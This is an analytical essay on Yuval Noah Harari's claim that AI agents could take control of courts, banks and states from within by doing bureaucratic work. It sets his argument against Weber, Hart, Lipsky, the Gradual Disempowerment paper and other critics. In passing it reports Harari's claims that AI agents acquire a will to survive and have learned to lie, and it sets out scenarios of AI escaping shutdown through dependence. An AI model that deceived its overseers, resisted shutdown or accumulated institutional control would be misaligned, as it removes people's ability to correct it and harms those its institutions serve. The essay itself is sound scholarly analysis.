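# Harari's argument that AI agents could outperform humans at bureaucracy, and what it means for the safety of institutions

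## What Harari argues, step by step

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian who trained at Oxford as a specialist in medieval and early modern warfare and became widely known for *Sapiens*, a history of the human species. He has written and lectured extensively about artificial intelligence since 2023, and since 2024 his central warning has been about its role in bureaucracy. He argues that courts, banks, governments and churches operate through words, in the form of statutes, contracts, ledgers and scriptures, and that AI systems are becoming better with words than people are. AI systems could therefore gain control of these organisations by doing the work inside them, without any visible rebellion.

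A bureaucracy is an organisation, such as a state agency, bank, court or church, that acts through offices, written rules and files. An institution is a lasting system of rules and roles that lets strangers cooperate, such as a legal system or a currency, and it usually needs several bureaucracies to run it. Institutional safety is an institution's ability to keep doing its job, to find and correct its errors, and to answer to the people it governs. Harari doesn't use this term, but his phrase "self-correcting mechanisms" comes close. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine *Noema* in autumn 2024, he used the phrase for the elections, courts and free media that let a democracy notice and reverse its government's mistakes. He added that elections alone are not enough, because a ruler who controls the courts and the press can keep holding elections and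 winning them.

A language model is an AI system that has learned to produce and interpret language from very large amounts of text. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as email, databases or payments. Today's agents are usually built around a language model. Harari uses "agent" more loosely, for anything that makes its own decisions and comes up with new things. In an El País interview (Jiménez Barca, 2026, *Yuval Noah Harari*), he said that a knife cannot decide whether to cut salad or kill someone, whereas an AI weapon on a drone could choose which building to hit.

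In a lecture at Oxford in May 2026, Harari used a coffee machine to explain the difference between automatic machines and agents. A machine that makes coffee when someone presses a button is merely automatic. If it watches its users for weeks, predicts that one of them wants an espresso and makes it unasked, it has learned something and made a decision. If it announces the next day that it has invented a new drink, it is an agent in the full sense, though he knows of no such machine on the market. Sina's *尤瓦尔·赫拉利最新演讲* (2026), a slightly abridged Chinese rendering of the lecture, includes his remark that none of this requires consciousness. In *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a review of Harari's 2024 book, Robinson objects that an AI only simulates thought. Harari could accept this, since his argument requires AI to make decisions but not to have an inner life.

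However, the loose definition includes a chess program and a social network's ranking software, neither of which sends emails or moves money. Evidence about those systems may not apply to the office agents that companies now sell.

### The argument in six steps

Harari has never set the argument out as a numbered proof. Assembled from his essays, interviews and lectures, it runs like this.

1. Strangers can cooperate because rules and documents give them grounds to trust each other. One person would probably lose a fight with a chimpanzee, Harari said at Oxford, but a million people would easily beat a million chimpanzees, because people can work together without being acquainted. Officials, bishops, accountants and bankers make this possible; on Sina's rendering, their real product is trust. Money is his favourite case. In an interview with the IMF (2024) he called it a story with no objective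 value, which still lets a person hand a stranger a worthless piece of paper and walk away with bread.

2. Written documents changed what it means to own something. Before writing, according to Harari (2024), in *Beware the AI bureaucrats*, an essay for the Financial Times, a person owned a field if the neighbours agreed that it was theirs, built no house on it and left its crops alone. The neighbours might not accept a sale to a foreigner. A distant king could not remember who held which field in hundreds of villages, and so had trouble taxing them. Then, about 5,000 years ago, Mesopotamian officials began to press signs into clay tablets, and owning a field came to mean that a tablet recorded it. Someone with the right tablet could win the field in court even if the neighbours had picked its fruit for years. Someone with the whole village's backing and no tablet owned nothing. Owners could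 now sell without asking anyone, and states could tax and pay armies. Power went to the people who wrote and kept the records, whom Harari calls the plumbers of the information network.

3. Inside such a system, a narrow skill with documents outweighs physical strength. Drop a corporate lawyer in the savannah and any lion is stronger. Inside the American legal system, Harari told *Noema*, the same lawyer is "more powerful than all the lions in the world put together", and the survival of lions does in fact depend on papers that lawyers draft and move about. The lawyer need not be clever in general. His example knows corporate tax law and cannot bake a cookie. In a talk at the Milan Leadership Forum, published on 30 October 2026, he used a banker who cannot handle an axe but can clear a forest by writing documents and passing them through the financial system, as Neely (2026), in *Bureaucracy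 is AI's habitat (Yuval Noah Harari)*, recounts.

4. AI can hold all of the documents at once, and no person can. No human remembers every law of a country or follows every transaction in a market, Harari said in a stage interview of July 2026, *The next 50 years*, but AI can. People run these networks, on his account, only because they have had no competition: "We are bad at finance, but horses are even worse." Memory is the part of this step that he actually argues for. A searchable database also holds every statute, and nobody expects it to run a court. What the step needs besides is skill in applying rules to cases, including the cases where the rules leave an official some discretion, that is, freedom to choose how a rule applies. That skill he mostly takes as given.

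5. AIs will therefore make the decisions. The Financial Times essay has AI bankers deciding on loans, and other AIs deciding who gets into university, who gets a job, who goes to jail and whose house the army bombs. Why people would allow this came up at Davos in January 2026. Harari's interviewer there, the neuroscientist Irene Tracey, pointed out that people still enjoy the Olympics although machines are faster, and might go on valuing human thinkers in the same way. He answered with an investor who has two advisers, a woman with a life story one can sympathise with and an AI that has no feelings and gives better advice. "Which one will you follow?" he asked, in the transcript that accompanies Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). It is a fair reply for investments, where the client chooses the adviser and can count the returns. It is weaker for a prison sentence,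 where the law says who decides and the defendant has no say in the matter.

6. AIs could end up in control of institutions from within, with no single system to switch off. "Why rebel against a system, if you can take it over from within?" the Financial Times essay concludes. Technology companies answer that they could always pull the plug. Harari accepts this for a confined malfunction, such as an unauthorised attempt to launch a missile. He rejects it for billions of AI bureaucrats spread across hospitals, schools and armies, because nobody can shut down all the hospitals, schools and armies of the world. He compares it to pulling the plug on the Industrial Revolution. Note that no machine in this step has to resist a shutdown. People have come to depend on the services, and that is enough.

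### How the claim changed between 2023 and 2026

Harari's first warnings about language models focused on culture and belief, and said little about bureaucracy. An essay he co-wrote in March 2023, quoted by the Hannah Arendt Center (2023), called language "the operating system of human culture", the source of myth and art as well as of law and money. His essay in The Economist, *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, developed the same image. (Econlib, which published a critical commentary, dates it to 28 April 2023.) He warned that machines would shape people's beliefs by producing political content, fake news and even scriptures for new cults. He treated law and money as things that stories had created, and did not yet describe AIs making bureaucratic decisions such as whether to approve a loan.

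In September 2023, at the CogX festival in London, Harari called AI "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself" (Fortune, 2023). By 2024 he said it was not a tool.

Bureaucracy became central to Harari's argument in *Nexus: A Brief History of Information Networks From the Stone Age to AI*, published in 2024. A summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, *Nexus, by Yuval Noah Harari*, describes the book as a history of four information technologies: stories, documents with the bureaucracies that handle them, sacred texts, and AI, the first of the four to act as an agent. The Financial Times essay and the *Noema* interview date from around the same time. In both, Harari played down what the machines could do. He called them "idiot savants" that were good at chess, protein folding or composing text but could not raise a robot army. He told *Noema* that AI was at its amoeba stage and that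 its Tyrannosaurus rex might arrive in 2040 or 2050. This low estimate helps his argument, because if a tax lawyer who cannot bake a cookie can have great power inside the right system, a limited AI can too, and even readers who think little of AI have reason to worry.

Harari's claims became less modest in 2026. At Davos that January he told his audience that "anything made of words will be taken over by AI", and he applied this to law, books and religion in turn. He did allow, there and at Oxford, that a law may have a spirit beyond its letter. The phrase "native bureaucrats" came later, in the Tanner Lecture on Human Values that he gave at Linacre College, Oxford, on 21 May. Video Highlight's *AI has hacked the code of human civilization* reproduces the description of the lecture's recording, which says that AIs can "effortlessly remember all laws, transactions, and scriptures" far better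 than any human. In July he spoke of a "bureaucratic native", and in Milan of a native bureaucrat again. "Native" means that AI functions best in a bureaucracy, whereas humans put up with bureaucracy because they cannot manage without it.

Harari makes two arguments for the same conclusion. In the 2024 version, AI needs only a narrow skill, but bureaucracy has to magnify that skill into broad power. The 2026 version assumes that AI is better than people at all kinds of language work. This premise is bolder but easier to test, since researchers can give lawyers and language models the same case file and compare the results.

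Harari has kept the contrast with killer robots since 2024. He repeated it on stage in July and on the Financial Times podcast *The Next Five*, as Dnevni avaz's *Umjetna inteligencija i kraj ljudske dominacije* (2026) reported. His dates have changed a good deal. In an interview with The Economist's editor-in-chief, which El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) covered at the start of September, he thought we might have passed some critical thresholds by 2028, and expected AIs to take control of the financial system. In a public conversation with the journalist Maria Ressa in London on 5 October, he was asked how much time remained to act and said, "Nobody has any idea."

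In the London conversation, Harari also makes an argument that does not depend on bureaucracy. There is "no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one", he said in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), and chickens do not control humans. This is in tension with what he told *Noema* two years before, that a state needs people who understand physics to build an atom bomb, but that those people generally take their orders from experts in ideology or theology, as in Iran, Israel and the Soviet Union. The physicists' superior knowledge of the subject did not put them in charge. Harari would presumably reply that the ideologues ruled through stories, and that AI is learning to tell those as well. That may be right, but then a takeover requires mastery of stories as well as of rules and files.

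### The objection that AI is helpless in the jungle

Some people find this hard to take seriously because AI works only in settings that humans have built. A chess program may be unbeatable at chess, but it cannot run without a power station. An AI left in a jungle could not mine iron, let alone equip an army. They conclude that AI systems are not true agents and will never challenge anyone outside the niches that people have made for them.

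Harari's Oxford lecture responds at length to the objection that AI cannot be an agent because it depends on a ready-made environment. According to Neely, nearly all of the forty-minute Milan talk was about this too. Harari replies that every known intelligence depends on a habitat it did not make, so if such dependence ruled out agency, no living thing would be an agent. A human on Mars is about as capable as a chess program in the jungle. Human intelligence works on Earth because trees, bacteria, insects and other organisms produced the conditions for it over four billion years. Fish and monkeys likewise depend on oceans and forests they did not create.

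Harari then makes his largest comparison, to the Great Oxygenation Event, when microbes filled the atmosphere with oxygen early in the history of life. Oxygen was poisonous to many organisms of the time, but animals such as mammals, which had done nothing to produce it, could later live in that air. Harari suggests that people have done something similar over several thousand years by filling a planet that had no language with words, data and bureaucratic procedure. This new environment may suit AI better than it suits the people who made it.

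The oxygen comparison answers the objection, because a thing can need a habitat and still be powerful there, but it is weak evidence for a takeover. Mammals do not need the continuing consent of the microbes, whereas AI systems run on electricity, hardware and access rights that people supply. People can also rewrite the rules of an office, while nobody can rewrite the chemistry of the air. How much these differences matter depends on step six, because if institutions have come to depend on the systems, the consent may be hard to withdraw in practice. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, judged the Milan forecasts to be "offered with more elegance than evidence", which seems fair at least for the oxygen comparison.

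### The benefits he grants

Harari wrote in the Financial Times that AI bureaucrats "are not necessarily bad" and might make systems more efficient and even fairer, and provide superior healthcare, education, justice and security. At Davos, he compared AIs to immigrants who travel at the speed of light and need no visa, and listed AI doctors, teachers and border guards among the benefits they would bring. In London, he named medicine, transport and schools as areas where AI could help, and said he wanted an end to the race towards superintelligence, not to all AI development.

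Given these concessions, a bank or ministry in Harari's account has good reason to take on AI and keep using it, because it gets quicker and perhaps better decisions. At Davos, he illustrated the point with a story he called part myth and part history. Vortigern, king of the Britons, was losing to the Picts and the Scots, so he hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries. They fought well and won. Then they noticed that the country was rich and its people weak and divided, and they took it. Harari said that rulers understand this risk with mercenaries but fail to see it with AI.

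The tale also shows where Harari's account is incomplete. The Anglo-Saxons wanted land, but the AI bureaucrats in his 2024 version do not seem to want anything much. In that version, the harm comes from systems that pursue a narrow goal inside a powerful structure. His main precedent is social media, whose algorithms were given the goal of increasing engagement and learned that outrage served it. Gardels, the editor who had interviewed Harari for *Noema*, wrote in *Hollywood Miscasts AI As The Terminator* that such systems resemble Hannah Arendt's portrait of Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official whose evil she attributed to a failure to think. By January 2026 Harari was saying that AI agents can acquire a will to survive and have learned to lie. Vortigern's mercenaries fit this later picture, but not the earlier one of AI as idiot savants.

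### Three claims that need separate evidence

"If laws are made of words, then AI will take over the legal system," Harari said at Davos. "Take over" can mean that AI becomes better at legal work than lawyers are, that courts delegate their decisions to it, or that humans then lose control of the courts. Any of these claims could be true while another is false, but Harari tends to move from one to the next within a sentence.

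The capability claim is that AI does bureaucratic work better than people, or soon will. It covers step four and any skill that step four assumes. Researchers can test it directly by comparing AI systems with lawyers, judges and clerks on the same tasks, as long as the tasks resemble the real work and do not merely reward a good memory.

The delegation claim is that people will let AI make the decisions that this work leads to. Greater capability makes that more likely but does not guarantee it, because a legislature can reserve a decision for a human judge however well a program performs. People can also delegate decisions to less capable systems, as social networks did when they let algorithms that Harari calls extremely primitive choose what people see. An organisation can also keep formal authority over a decision that an AI effectively makes. Harari described to *Noema* two accounts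 of how the Israeli army used AI to find targets in Gaza. In one, officers bombed what the system selected with very little checking. In the other, the system drew attention to a building, and analysts then examined the evidence before anyone fired. He did not know which account to believe and thought that practice had probably varied during the war. The organisation chart would look the same in both cases. Neely argues that once a company connects a system's outputs to decisions, money and permissions, the system has institutional power, whether or not anyone calls it an agent. Harari thinks people "are still in control" for now and can stay there if they make the right decisions, so the delegation claim is a forecast that people can still prevent from coming true.

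The danger claim is that institutions run in this way will escape human control or do serious harm. Harari gives two reasons. The first is that AI is "very, very fallible", as he told *Noema*, so a state that concentrates its information and decisions in one such system will sooner or later make a terrible mistake and have no mechanism to correct it. The second is that the AI will be so capable that people can no longer follow what it does or take back the authority they gave it. Better models would reduce the first danger and might well increase the second, so a high score on a test of legal reasoning is reassuring only about the first.

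Harari does not think all institutions are equally exposed. He thinks dictatorships are easier targets, because an AI that learns to manipulate one paranoid ruler can control the whole state. In the Spotmedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he granted that even a super-Machiavellian AI would find it difficult to amass power in a decentralised democracy such as the United States. If it learned to manipulate the president, it would still face Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press and large corporations. That protection depends on those bodies continuing to make their own judgments, and it would weaken if they all came to rely on the same few AI systems.

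## Whether command of words and rules amounts to power

In Harari's example, a lawyer is more powerful than any lion because courts, police and land registries act on the lawyer's documents. But a filing clerk also handles documents all day and commands almost nobody, so skill with files is not enough to give someone power. Sociologists and legal philosophers have spent about a century studying what else power requires. Most of their work predates AI, and some of it supports Harari's argument better than his own examples do.

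### Weber on files and officials

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of bureaucracy in *Economy and Society*, published shortly after his death in 1920. In the modern bureaucracy he described, each office has a fixed area of responsibility and a place in a hierarchy. Trained, salaried, full-time officials decide by general rules and keep written files so that their successors can continue their work. Weber thought bureaucracy was faster, more exact and more predictable than government by local notables or royal favourites, and he compared its advantage to that of machinery over handicraft. It is predictable largely because officials treat identical cases alike, without affection or hatred, so a merchant can plan around their decisions.

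AI systems fit this description fairly well. They don't sleep, they can read the whole file, and they have no relatives who could benefit from their decisions. If Weber was right about why bureaucracy displaced its rivals, the same pressures should favour software over clerks. Their predictability is doubtful, however. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi warn in *AI as Social Technology*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, that a language model may give very different answers to officials who word the same question differently. Officials with an agenda can learn which wording produces the answer they want.

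Weber also explained how officials gain power over the rulers they serve, which is closer to Harari's worry. Compared with trained officials, a monarch, president or parliament is a dilettante. Officials know the files and protect their advantage by keeping that knowledge secret. Weber's example was Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose decrees against serfdom came to nothing because his officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas. He thought only businessmen could hold their own against officials, because they had to know the facts of their own field better than any ministry to survive. On this account, officials' power depends on what other people can find out for themselves. A company that gets its market knowledge from the same AI system as its regulator has given up part of the protection that independent knowledge provides.

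Another of Weber's ideas supports Harari's argument. Weber held that people living under legal rule obey "impersonal orders" and not the ruler as a person, a point Hartzog and Silbey (2026) quote in a footnote in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. If that is right, a tax demand has the same force when a program drafts it, because the taxpayer was never obeying the drafter.

Yet Weber denied that being indispensable makes anyone powerful. If it did, he wrote, slaves would have ruled the societies that depended on their labour. He also noticed that a good bureaucracy will work for nearly anyone. An occupying army needs to replace only the people at the top, and the other officials carry on. Both remarks count against the last step of Harari's argument, in which people's dependence on AI is enough to give AI control. A hospital depends completely on electricity without being controlled by it. The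 Prussian officials had careers, status and opinions of their own as well as knowledge, and they could quietly agree to do nothing.

The "idiot savant" AI that Harari described in 2024 has none of these. Weber's theory predicts that such an AI would be a very efficient instrument, but not who would control it. The AI agents in Harari's 2026 speeches, which have acquired a will to survive, look more like the Prussians.

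### What laws need besides words

The condition "if laws are made of words" is far from certain. The best-known reason for doubting it comes from the Oxford philosopher H.L.A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that forbids vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether the rule covers a child's electric toy car. Hart thought that careful drafting could not prevent such cases, because legislators can't foresee everything and haven't decided what they want in cases they didn't foresee. Here, they haven't decided how much peace in the park to give up for the pleasure of children with toy cars. Hart called this the open texture of law. At the edges of a rule, an official has to choose, because even a better reader could not find the answer in the text.

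This is a weak objection to AI's ability. A language model can consider what a rule is for, compare the toy car with a pram or a motorbike, and draft a ruling. If the legislature never decided a question, a human judge has no decision to consult either. How well models do this has to be tested in experiments with lawyers and judges.

Hart's point is more about authority. He compared a court to the scorer in a game, whose ruling is final even when it is wrong. Spectators can keep their own score and be right, but their score doesn't count. In these terms, an AI that remembers every statute is a well-informed spectator. Its answers become law only if officials accept them as law, because for Hart a legal system rests on officials sharing a standard for what counts as valid. So even if an AI masters the words, Harari's capability claim doesn't establish his delegation claim, because people would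 still have to give the AI authority.

But they may take it without noticing. Hart added that if a scorer keeps departing from the scoring rule and the players keep accepting it, the game has changed to "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says. A court whose judges sign whatever a program drafts would still have human judges and valid judgments, but its law would be whatever the program tended to write.

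Harari raised his own version of the objection at Davos in January 2026. According to a transcript of the talk, he contrasted people who have killed a gay son over a few words in the Bible with people who put the spirit of love above the letter of the law. Until now this conflict has been between human groups and within individuals, but he expects it to become one between humans and AIs, which will be "the new masters of words". The human side rests on feelings and wisdom that words can't express, and he said there is so far no evidence that AIs feel anything.

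This treats a law's purpose and mercy as one thing, though lawyers usually keep them apart. People can state a law's purpose, such as quiet in the park, and argue about it, and an AI might well serve that purpose better than a tired official who sticks to the letter of the law. An official who shows mercy bends a rule because of the state of the person in front of him, which may not be in the file at all. If Harari means mercy, he has conceded that AI takes over only part of the law, and he doesn't say how large a part. He might answer that most legal work never involves mercy. That is probably true of company filings and parking fines, but much less so of sentencing or asylum. Researchers can study this by giving judges and models cases in which the rule and sympathy favor different outcomes.

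### Where discretion goes

Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, made a related point about front-line officials in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Teachers, police officers and welfare workers have too many clients, too little time, and rules that conflict, so they decide whom to see first, which rules to enforce and which forms to leave unprocessed. Their habits become the policy that people experience, even when it differs from the statute. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites Lipsky among others for the observation that human judgement filters even rigid laws, which keeps states at least loosely tied to human needs. But the same discretion also lets a police officer wave one driver on and stop the next because of his skin colour.

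Farrell and Shalizi doubt that software can replace this judgement. They quote the computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who compared front-line officials with what they called street-level algorithms. An official uses an unusual case to refine their understanding of the policy, while the algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training, perhaps with misplaced confidence. Farrell and Shalizi think language models have the same weakness, because every statistical model gives up some performance in rare cases to perform well on average.

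The argument is convincing for a program that sorts benefit claims into two piles, but less so for a model that can read a long file, point out that the case is odd and explain why. Such a model still doesn't learn from its own decisions by default, but an office could record its rulings and show them to the model next time, roughly as courts do with precedents. The weakness seems to depend a good deal on how the office sets up the system.

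If front-line officials lose their discretion, somebody else may gain it. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis studied this in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), using the Dutch agencies for student grants and traffic fines. At first, officials decided cases from files. Later, they worked at screens that narrowed their choices. In the end, computers settled nearly all cases without an official, and the important choices fell to the people who had turned the law into software. Hartzog and Silbey, crediting the legal scholar Ari Waldman, observe the same shift with AI. Decisions move "upstream", for example from people who know healthcare to people who know coding. A bad caseworker affects only one caseload, but a wrong choice upstream produces a correlated error, meaning the same mistake in many cases at once because one system decides them all.

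On this account, Harari has named the wrong beneficiary, because power moves from the clerk to the designer, who is also human. A reply that seems strong is that the Dutch designers could read their own rules, since someone had written each one down. The rule a language model applies to an odd case emerges from training without anyone writing it, and even the company that trained the model can't fully describe it. Some of the discretion that Bovens and Zouridis could trace to an identifiable office may therefore end up with no one. If so, Harari has much of what he needs for his argument, even if the AI doesn't want anything.

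The claim that AI could outperform people also applies only to bureaucratic work that has a standard of success, which the most political work lacks. Officials constantly trade off goals that have no common measure. Farrell and Shalizi take an example from Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, and two co-authors. The Work Projects Administration, a Depression-era American agency, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. They also quote the computer scientist Benjamin Recht: "you can't optimize a trade-off." An AI could propose a compromise, but no test could show that its compromise was better, because people disagree about what would make it better.

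### Orders and the people who carry them out

Harari's Mesopotamian landowner could win a field with a clay tablet only because the king had men who would remove the neighbours. At Davos, Harari acknowledged that engineers make weapons and soldiers use them, but argued that to build an army somebody must first persuade thousands of strangers to cooperate, which takes words. This explains recruitment well, but it is less useful for explaining what happens when a soldier receives an order he thinks is wrong. Hartzog and Silbey recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 declined to report to his superiors an apparent American missile launch that turned out to be a false alarm.

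Kulveit and colleagues regard such refusals as one of the main checks on governments. If a regime antagonises its army and police too much, they may stage a coup or stand aside while others overthrow it. This check would weaken if AI ran surveillance and autonomous weapons did the fighting. That makes Harari's contrast between digital bureaucrats and killer robots less sharp than he suggests. Whoever controls the documents is secure against human refusal only when machines also supply the force, though those machines would be following orders rather than rebelling.

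But much bureaucratic power needs no force. A bank can refuse a loan, and a welfare office can stop a payment, without calling on soldiers. The applicant has to find someone willing to reverse the decision. The objection from enforcement does little to weaken Harari's argument in these cases.

### Who would gain the power

Some people hope that AI will give rulers back the power that, in Weber's account, officials took from them. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote in March 2025 that orders now lose some fidelity at each level of management, whereas millions of AI agents would carry them out in unison. He noted that Republicans were also advancing a theory of absolute presidential control over the executive branch. Kulveit and colleagues list the same attraction among the reasons states will adopt AI. An AI official, if its makers control it successfully,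 builds no power base, takes no bribes and never defies an order out of conviction.

Farrell and Shalizi, who quote Ball in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using language models will be harder to control than enthusiasts hope or critics fear. Chinese leaders, for example, have long judged provincial officials by statistics such as GDP growth, so officials have learned to falsify them. If the leaders turn to AI-written reports, officials will presumably plant documents for the AI to read.

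*Gradual Disempowerment* contains the most developed account of how everyone could lose. It starts from the observation that economies and states serve people tolerably well, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because economies and states need people. The paper argues that this need matters more than deliberate steering and is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need people. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and workers have received around 60% of its income for over a century. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

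If AI did most of the work, tax revenue would come increasingly from AI profits, and a government would lose less by neglecting its citizens. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue, which can afford to be less responsive because they depend less on taxpayers. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing law means. Remedies could also backfire. If the state supported people who no longer had work, it would gain leverage over them just as they were losing theirs over it. All of this could happen without anyone seizing power, even if each AI system did exactly what its user asked.

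Weber's remark that slaves were indispensable but powerless looks like a serious objection to the idea that being needed protects people. The difference is probably that workers, taxpayers and conscripts could withhold what others needed from them, by striking, evading taxes or deserting, while slaves mostly could not. If so, power requires both that others depend on you and that you can refuse them. An AI that never refuses gains no power from an institution's dependence on it, but the people it replaces still lose theirs. The public could therefore become powerless without the AI becoming powerful, which Harari's talk of a takeover tends to obscure.

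It is hard to say how strong this mechanism is. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and is still one, which suggests that established institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. But Norway still taxes its citizens and needs them to work. *Gradual Disempowerment* concerns a state that does neither, and there is no clear historical example of one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a different objection, that such accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stalled while institutions still needed people for much of the work, the process would stall too.

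In an interview reported in Tech Times UK's *AI Could Leave Humans With Less Control* (2026), the historian Jill Lepore described an emerging "artificial state", in which machines make public decisions without people's consent and corporations ultimately control the machines. She rejects the idea that this is inevitable and calls the technology industry's fatalism a "bogus premise".

Harari's favourite precedent fits Lepore's account at least as well as his own. In the Financial Times essay, he points out that Lenin and Mussolini both edited newspapers before they ruled countries, and that social media algorithms now do the editor's job. But Lenin used his newspaper for his own ends, while the algorithms pursued user engagement because companies made money from it, and the companies could have chosen another goal. Harari can fairly reply that nobody at the companies asked for outrage, though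 the companies did keep the money that engagement brought in.

Farrell and Shalizi give an older example of how much the owner of a classification scheme can gain. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed poor grain with just enough good grain to move it into a higher-priced grade. Farmers knew they were losing money but had trouble explaining how, because the scheme looked technical.

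Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) dispute the picture of AI as a new kind of official. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they argue that large models organise information that people have produced, and so belong with markets, libraries and bureaucracies rather than with minds. Market prices compress facts about production, census categories compress facts about a population, and language models compress a vast body of text. All of them lose information. Before 2008, for example, central banks watched a few key variables and missed the trouble building up in housing. On this view, AI is a technique for handling information, somewhat like double-entry bookkeeping, and not the kind of thing that could take over a bureaucracy.

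The comparison is somewhat dated, since companies now build agents out of language models, and the paper set "more agentive systems" apart from the models it discussed. The comparison could also support Harari's argument, because markets and bureaucracies have ruined plenty of lives without having intentions. If a system without a mind can already govern people in a way that no single person chose, his argument may not need AI to be an agent.

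In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect control to stay mainly with people and existing institutions, even with advanced AI. They argue that progress in AI methods, the building of useful applications and the adoption of those applications happen at different speeds, and they put the big economic and social effects decades away. A model's test score is weak evidence of whether a product built on it is useful, and an office still has to fit a useful product to its own habits and liabilities. Their argument is the most direct challenge to the delegation claim, and records of what governments have adopted can help test it.

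This argument has a gap, however. The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to concluding from gradual effects that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Kulveit and colleagues also expect gradual effects, but think gradualness is part of the danger. Ten uneventful years would therefore be consistent with both accounts. They differ on whether people can resume making decisions once AI has been making them for a while.

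Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, argue that AI will make institutions decay even when everyone uses it as intended. Staff who hand tasks to AI lose expertise or never acquire it. Automated decisions remove chances for someone to object. People also deal with each other less and trust each other less. In one study they cite, 54% of workers who received sloppy AI-generated material from a colleague came to see that colleague as less creative, and 42% as less trustworthy. This loss of trust matters for Harari's argument because he regards trust as what officials really produce.

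In their sharpest example, a taxpayer learns that she owes $100,000. When she contests it, the government can say only that its AI system found the debt and that the system is thought to be accurate. She has been given no reasons that she could dispute, and she can't tell whether a similar person would get the same bill. A language model can supply reasons in fluent prose, but they may not be what produced the decision, a doubt that also applies to a judge's written reasons.

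Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, responded to the claim that AI destroys institutions by asking "compared to" what. Someone who can't afford a lawyer is choosing between imperfect AI help and no help. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the exchange for Jotwell, found this fair but somewhat beside the point, since Hartzog and Silbey are concerned more with how institutions sustain themselves than with what they produce. He also thought that commitment to institutional roles had been collapsing well before AI, which he likened to an accelerant poured on a house already on fire. That seems about right, and because *How AI Destroys Institutions* describes institutions largely as they are supposed to work, it can't show how much AI would add to the decay.

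Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, rejects the premise that AI is competent with language. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn what it means. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islanders and learns to imitate their messages. It manages small talk, but when a bear attacks one of the islanders, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer. As a forecast that language models would stay poor at hard problems, this has held up poorly. Harari's argument also requires only that AI produce good rulings, not that it understand them. But Bender's scepticism doesn't make the danger less likely, because institutions sometimes buy systems that don't work, and an incompetent system with authority can do a lot of harm.

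These accounts dispute different parts of Harari's argument, and different observations would count against them.

| Account | What it disputes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | None of the three claims. They give the danger claim a different cause. | States or firms that need little human work or tax and still answer to the public for decades |
| Farrell and colleagues | The danger claim, where it treats AI as a party that takes over | Office agents that persistently pursue aims no user, owner or official gave them |
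| Narayanan and Kapoor | The delegation claim, and through it the danger claim | Courts, banks and ministries that quickly hand over serious decisions and then fail to take them back |
| Hartzog and Silbey | The capability claim. They expect delegation and harm. | Institutions that adopt AI widely and become better at explaining decisions and correcting errors |
| Lepore | The danger claim's culprit, which for her is the owners | Companies that try to redirect or stop their own systems and can't |
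| Bender | The capability claim | Models that match experts on cases unlike anything in their training text |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. Rising figures would be good evidence of delegation, but they would not show whether people could still reverse it, which an institution can find out only by trying.

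## Decisions already handed to software

Companies and governments gave software authority over people well before language models existed, and some later tried to take it back. Most of that software was simple, and one of the worst failures, in Australia, came from dividing a number by 26. These systems are useful for testing Harari's argument because they had a great deal of authority but very little skill, which makes it possible to consider the two separately.

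### Feeds that maximise engagement

Harari's main precedent is the social media feed. In the Financial Times essay, he says ranking algorithms learned to spread greed, hate and fear, and calls this "a major reason" for today's conspiracy theories, fake news and social unrest. Whether the algorithms favour posts that stir up these feelings needs a different test from whether seeing those posts changes people enough to unsettle a society.

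The best evidence for the first half comes from Twitter, whose algorithm ranked posts by predicting whether a user would retweet them, reply, linger on them and so on. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of posts in February 2023 for each of 806 American users: the ten that the algorithm put first, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then rated both sets, mixed together. The algorithm's posts expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, which is enough to move a post from the middle of the chronological set to roughly the 68th percentile. They also expressed more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations, and more anxiety, which is close to the fear Harari names. The survey did not ask about greed.

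Users felt worse about their political opponents after reading the posts the algorithm chose, and they didn't say they preferred the political ones. So a feed built for engagement did favour hostility, which fits Harari's account of the mechanism well.

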